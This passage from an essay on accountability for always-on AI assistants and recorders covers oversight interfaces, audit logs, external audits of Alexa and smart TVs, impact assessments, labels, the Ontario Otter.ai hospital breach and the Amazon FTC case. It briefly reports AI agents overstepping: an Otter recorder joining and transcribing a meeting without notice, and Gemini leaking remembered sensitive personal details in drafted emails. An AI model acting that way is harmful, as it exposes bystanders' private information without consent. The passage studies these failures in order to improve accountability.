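Most overseers began by re-marking every answer, which was slow and left many of them frustrated. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits. They felt they did better when they concentrated on answers where a mistake was likely or would matter most, such as those of students on the edge of failing. They asked for a clear role, insight into the system's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful contribution and contact with others doing the same job.

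Faas and colleagues combined these requests with research on work design to produce 12 design considerations. For example, an interface could have a button to change a mark but none to accept one, so that overseers don't feel they must decide every case. Some ideas have drawbacks. Several participants wanted a friendly, humanlike AI colleague, which might make the work more pleasant but also make people trust the system too much. The study had only 12 participants and didn't test whether any of the designs help people find more errors, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for proving solutions.

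The person reviewing activity scores would benefit from a similar redesign. The company could show the reviewer the employee's work and calendar before the score, limit the number of cases per day, and protect reviewers who often disagree with managers. All of this requires the company to set aside paid time for reviewing.

At home, nobody has the job of overseeing the system. The couple would be supervising their assistant while cooking, talking to a friend and watching a child, and they can't be expected to stay alert for a mistake that may happen once a year. A household system therefore has to be safe when nobody is paying attention, which is a good reason to control the front door with fixed rules even if the AI model is usually right.

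## Records, audits, labels and liability

If a home assistant lets the wrong person in despite fixed rules for the front door, somebody has to find out why, fix the problem and perhaps pay for the damage. Accountability means having to answer to someone for something, with consequences. Publishing an annual privacy report doesn't make a company accountable if no customer or regulator can act on a bad report.

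Responsibility for an always-on system is often split. Ferreira traces responsibility for an agent's conduct to whoever authorised it to act, and says an identifiable owner must always be able to shut it down. In the kitchen, the couple authorised the assistant to order dinner, but Amazon runs the assistant. A dinner guest might need answers from both the couple and Amazon, but has no contract with either.

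### The recorder that joined a hospital meeting

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a breach at an online meeting of hospital doctors on September 23, 2024. Otter.ai's recorder joined without notice, transcribed the discussion of seven patients, and emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript.

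The Otter account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. The meeting invitation still went to his personal email address, and in September 2024 he installed Otter and gave it access to his calendar. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that his AI agent attended the meeting although he did not.

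The hospital had to answer to the commissioner, but it couldn't establish where all the copies were. Of the 65 people on the email's recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the data, but he didn't respond. More than a year after the meeting, the commissioner's office told the hospital to make the request itself.

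The hospital discovered the recording only because Otter emailed its summary to everyone. If Otter had sent it only to the account holder, probably nobody else would have known.

### What a log should contain

A log of who had opened the transcript would have helped the hospital. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, argues that systems should leave evidence of who accessed which data, under what policy, for what purpose and with what result. For home assistants, Zhou lists six things to record whenever a device calls an outside service. An invented entry for the couple's Thai dinner might look like this:

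| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the call | A resident asked for dinner |
| Data sent | Type of food, price limit, address |
| Service used | A restaurant delivery company |
| Result returned | One available meal, $38 |
| Action taken | Order placed |
| User's confirmation | Approved by an adult |

With such entries, the couple could work out whether an unwanted order came from a misheard request or from an approval that nobody gave. The log is useful only if it covers the right events and nobody has altered it. It can't show what people did with information after they read it. If a host opens a summary and repeats the guest's news at work, the log shows only that the host opened the summary.

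A complete log of a home or an office is itself surveillance. *VisionClaw* (2026) tested an always-on AI agent in smart glasses and kept a timestamped log of every voice command, tool call and response. Only four members of the research team wore the glasses, partly because continuous capture raised privacy concerns that the team preferred to manage internally. A family that kept the same log would have a dated record of everything anyone had asked the assistant.

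Records can reveal private information even after the words are removed. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) analysed three weeks of wireless traffic from a flat with smart devices. The researchers kept only the length of the encrypted contents and grouped the traffic into one-second intervals, but could still reconstruct a detailed picture of the residents, their devices and their routines. An abusive partner could likewise use a log containing only times to learn when the other partner was out.

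Designers can reduce this risk by recording fewer fields, deleting entries sooner and limiting who can read them, but each of these measures makes investigation harder. The Ontario hospital reported its breach 85 days after the meeting, so the entries from that meeting would have been gone from a log with a 30-day limit before the commissioner opened a file. A better rule would delete entries after 30 days but preserve the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains, although this works only if the person finds out within 30 days.

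Role-based access lets people see only the log entries they need. A guest might see which sensors were active during dinner, while an investigator could see who later opened the summary. At home, however, the account holder usually assigns the roles. A log that copies from the assistant's memory also creates a second store of sensitive data to protect.

People who attend recorded meetings may care more about controlling the recording than about deleting it. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of AI-written minutes in automotive engineering, asked 38 people to rate four privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). Being able to start and stop recording easily averaged 1.76, and automatic removal of personal data averaged 1.87. Deleting the recording after processing averaged 2.58, as did requiring a person to approve the minutes before they enter a database. Those last two features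 work best when approval comes before deletion, because nobody can check disputed minutes against a deleted recording.

### Testing devices from outside

The company that runs a system usually controls its logs, so outsiders need other ways to check it. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested Amazon's speakers without its cooperation:

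1. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest such as fashion, dating or pets. A tenth account served as a control.
2. On each of the nine speakers they installed the 50 most-reviewed add-on services, or "skills", in that category, and played sample requests through a computer voice.
3. A custom router recorded which internet addresses each speaker contacted.
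4. They then visited 200 websites while logged in to each account, and recorded the advertisements and how much advertisers bid to show them.

Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted third parties, some of which specialised in advertising and tracking. Installing the skills made no clear difference to advertisers' bids, but after the speakers had run them, six of the nine invented customers attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The study's headline figure of bids up to 30 times higher should be treated with caution, because it comes from the health and fitness account, whose bids overall did not differ significantly from the control's.

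The team also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, and found that Amazon had inferred advertising interests for three of the nine. Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed this practice before the researchers published it. Their work improved accountability, although the study is old and predates Alexa+.

The traffic was encrypted, so Iqbal and colleagues could see where data went but not what it contained. They also couldn't follow it after it reached Amazon, so they had to infer its use from the advertisements. Researchers can sometimes get further. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) decrypted traffic from apps on an Apple Vision Pro headset by installing its own security certificate, and Schönherr's team took full control of an Echo. Both methods require access that a guest in someone's home doesn't have.

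Profiling happens on company servers, so a later audit relied on legal requests for data instead of network traffic. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. Google sometimes assigned arbitrary labels to accounts nobody had used, and labels from both Google and Amazon could take days to appear. Apple returned no profiling labels for Siri. Auditors using this method see only what the company hands over. In the earlier Alexa study, Amazon left the advertising-interest files out of its later replies for five accounts, including one for which it had previously supplied them.

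Audits can also test whether a privacy control works. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, 2024) examined software on Samsung and LG televisions that periodically captures what is on the screen to identify it. The software worked even when the television was only a display for another device, but opting out stopped the traffic to the tracking servers. If a guest plugged a laptop into the couple's television, the guest's privacy would depend on whether the couple had opted out.

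Auditors can find omissions in a service's privacy policy by comparing it with the service's network traffic. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an audit of 20 chatbots, found that three services' policies listed some of the companies that received user data but omitted Microsoft Clarity, which received readable text from conversations. Chatbots aren't always-on, but the same comparison would also work for the app that comes with a meeting recorder.

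Agents with memory can leak personal details, and the user may not notice. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether emails sent by Google's Gemini included personal details that it remembered but that the conversation had not supplied. Gemini disclosed 59 of the details (71 per cent) at least once, including a miscarriage and heavy drinking with blackouts. The researchers call this a proof of concept. The result makes it plausible that an assistant drafting a party invitation could reveal why a friend won't want wine.

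An audit can show what a particular version of a device did under test, but not what happened in someone's kitchen on a given evening. The next software update may also change the result.

### Assessments before deployment

Researchers usually audit a product after people have bought it. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out beforehand who a system could harm, how likely and severe the harm is, and how to reduce the risk. The GDPR requires one when data processing is likely to create a high risk for people. An assessment can start when the product is little more than an idea. For *Privy* (2025), 13 experts reviewed privacy assessments of two product concepts, including an AI meeting assistant, and rated the relevance and severity of the risks.

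That concept's description mentioned access to "users' video and audio data stream". An assessor who took the wording literally could miss the outside client, who isn't a user. Assessments cover only the systems that an organisation knows about. The Ontario hospital had never approved Otter, and an assessment of its approved software would not have covered a recorder on a former doctor's own device. The commissioner therefore also recommended a technical measure, an online "lobby" where the host must admit each participant.

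Many developers publish too little for others to assess. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, released in November 2026, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) reviewed papers on 93 AI systems for home monitoring and care. For 24 systems, they found either no governance mechanism, such as human oversight or a way to override the system, or too little information to judge. They call this a gap in readiness and reporting, and warn that it does not prove safeguards were absent. They also did not count privacy protection alone as governance of a system's decisions, so some of the 24 may have protected data well.

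The gap was largest among systems that only analysed data, raised alerts or made recommendations, at 20 of 67, compared with 1 of 14 among those that prepared an action for a person to authorise. A false alert about a father with dementia can send someone to his door, but developers may think that alerts need no governance because a human decides what to do. The 93 papers are a poor guide to products on sale, since more than half described prototypes or laboratory tests and only four described systems in sustained use.

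### Labels and certification

A label can give buyers some of this information before they buy. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues had 180 people bid for smart devices in an experiment that gave them a financial reason to bid honestly. Participants would pay a significant premium for better security and privacy, most of all for cloud storage that didn't identify them. They valued extra login security least, mainly because it is a nuisance. In an earlier survey by the same group, people's views of a device's risk did not always match their willingness to buy it.

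These experiments support the claim that a clear label can change what people buy. They are weaker evidence of its effect in a busy shop, where it competes with price, brand and discounts. They also measured what buyers want for themselves, and a label on the box doesn't inform other people around the device, such as a cleaner, who never see the packaging.

The United States has been working on such a label since 2023. According to *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's communications regulator, the voluntary label will combine a "Cyber Trust Mark" with a code that buyers can scan for more detail in a public registry. The label's first lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, and the non-profit ioXt Alliance took over in April 2026.

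No product carries the Cyber Trust Mark yet. The Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the FCC hopes products will carry labels in 2027, but hasn't settled the security requirements and tests. It has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years and that administrators check samples of products already on sale. These checks matter more than the renewal because a speaker can change overnight. Certification wouldn't shield a manufacturer from lawsuits.

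Even a reliable Cyber Trust Mark would mostly concern security. A speaker can resist hackers and still send its maker every accidental recording. Because the scheme is for consumer products, it would probably exclude a meeting recorder sold to companies.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory and covers most connected products, at home and at work. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited security flaws from September 11, 2026. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, when manufacturers must fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and use the CE mark to show that their products comply. The act also requires products to process only the data necessary for their intended purpose. This requirement binds manufacturers directly, unlike Article 25 of the GDPR. But the manufacturer defines the intended purpose, so a wristband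 sold to help people remember whole days could still process a great deal of data.

Neither scheme's mark proves what a device does in use. *AVP-Inspect* treats privacy labels and policies as developers' claims, which only an app's behaviour can confirm. *From Seeing to Acting* warns against a single privacy score because it can hide very different failures. A recorder might score well on encryption but badly on letting bystanders refuse recording.

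### What Amazon kept after parents asked for deletion

Some failures will probably stay hidden unless an authority can demand internal records. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. When parents did ask, Amazon allegedly failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. The government also alleged that Amazon promised users they could delete their voice and location data but kept some of it for years, and that it used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. Children's recordings were especially valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

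No parent or outside researcher could have seen this from the app, where the recording would have disappeared. Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children’s Data* traces the case to a complaint that privacy advocates made in 2019, but the court order did not come until July 2023.

Amazon settled for a $25 million penalty, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. EPIC put the number of children with their own Alexa profiles at more than 800,000, so the penalty was at most about $31 per child. The changes required by the order probably mattered more. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them, and honour requests to delete voice and location data. The order also bans misleading statements about deletion.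 Under the terms the FTC announced, Amazon may not create or improve any product using data that a customer has asked it to delete.

The order protects children better than it protects guests. A parent can ask Amazon to delete a child's data, but a guest has no profile and may not know there is any data to delete.

On the day it announced the Alexa case, the FTC also accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor access customers' private videos. Limiting access by role would have addressed that problem.

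### Lawsuits and responsibility for the design

Private lawsuits can continue after regulators stop. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle allowed a long-running case over accidental Alexa recordings to proceed as a nationwide class action for registered users, which leaves out unregistered guests. In August 2025 Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in California, alleging that its notetaker had recorded an online meeting he joined without an Otter account, and that the company used such conversations to train its AI. His position resembles that of the client in the office meeting. Both cases started from allegations, and a decision to let a case proceed doesn't mean the company broke the law.

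A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents and pay damages. But it requires someone who knows about the recording, can afford to sue and can show that the law recognises the harm. Settlements without an admission of wrongdoing also leave the facts unresolved, as in the Google and Apple cases.

These claims mostly target the company that runs the service. According to Mediafax, the GDPR also holds the service provider responsible, and that may be a different company from the one that made the device. A manufacturer could then sell a recorder with no audible signal and leave the provider and the wearer responsible for what it captures. Guido Scorza's proposal would close that gap by holding manufacturers responsible for designs that make privacy violations too easy.

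The case for holding makers liable is that they can often prevent the harm most easily. Adding a chime to Siri Recap, for example, would take much less effort than having every wearer warn every companion. Makers can object that any phone can record secretly and that they cannot design to a standard of "too easy". A court could make the test more definite by asking whether the maker had rejected a practical, safer version. It could also consider whether the device records by default. Jenna Sherman, the director of the campaign group UltraViolet, distinguishes such a device from one whose owner consciously chooses to record, Mediafax reports.

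Current European product law wouldn't help much when an always-on device invades someone's privacy. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for an invasion of privacy alone.

### Tracing a leaked remark

Suppose a colleague learns that the friend who came to dinner has stopped drinking. A host may have mentioned it or forwarded a Bee summary, or an assistant may have put it in an email. The hosts can check their sent messages and the app, but they can also delete the evidence. In the EU, the friend could ask Amazon for any personal data it holds about them, but Amazon would first have to recognise them in a transcript stored under someone else's account. Under the household exemption, the hosts may not have to answer at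 all.

Researchers could test whether the same assistant discloses such secrets, and the result might make one explanation more likely. Amazon could check whether its staff or software had accessed the transcript, and a regulator could require it to do so. None of them could rule out that a host had told someone the secret in person.

Suppose a competitor learns what the client said in the office meeting. If the company owns the recorder's account, its administrator may be able to list everyone who received the summary or opened the transcript. The client can ask for that list, and the company has a commercial reason to cooperate. The employee could ask too, through a works council if there is one, without accusing the manager personally. If the manager recorded the meeting on a private Bee, the company has no log to check. It would have to ask the manager for the sharing history, much as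 the Ontario hospital relied on its former doctor to ask Otter to delete the data.
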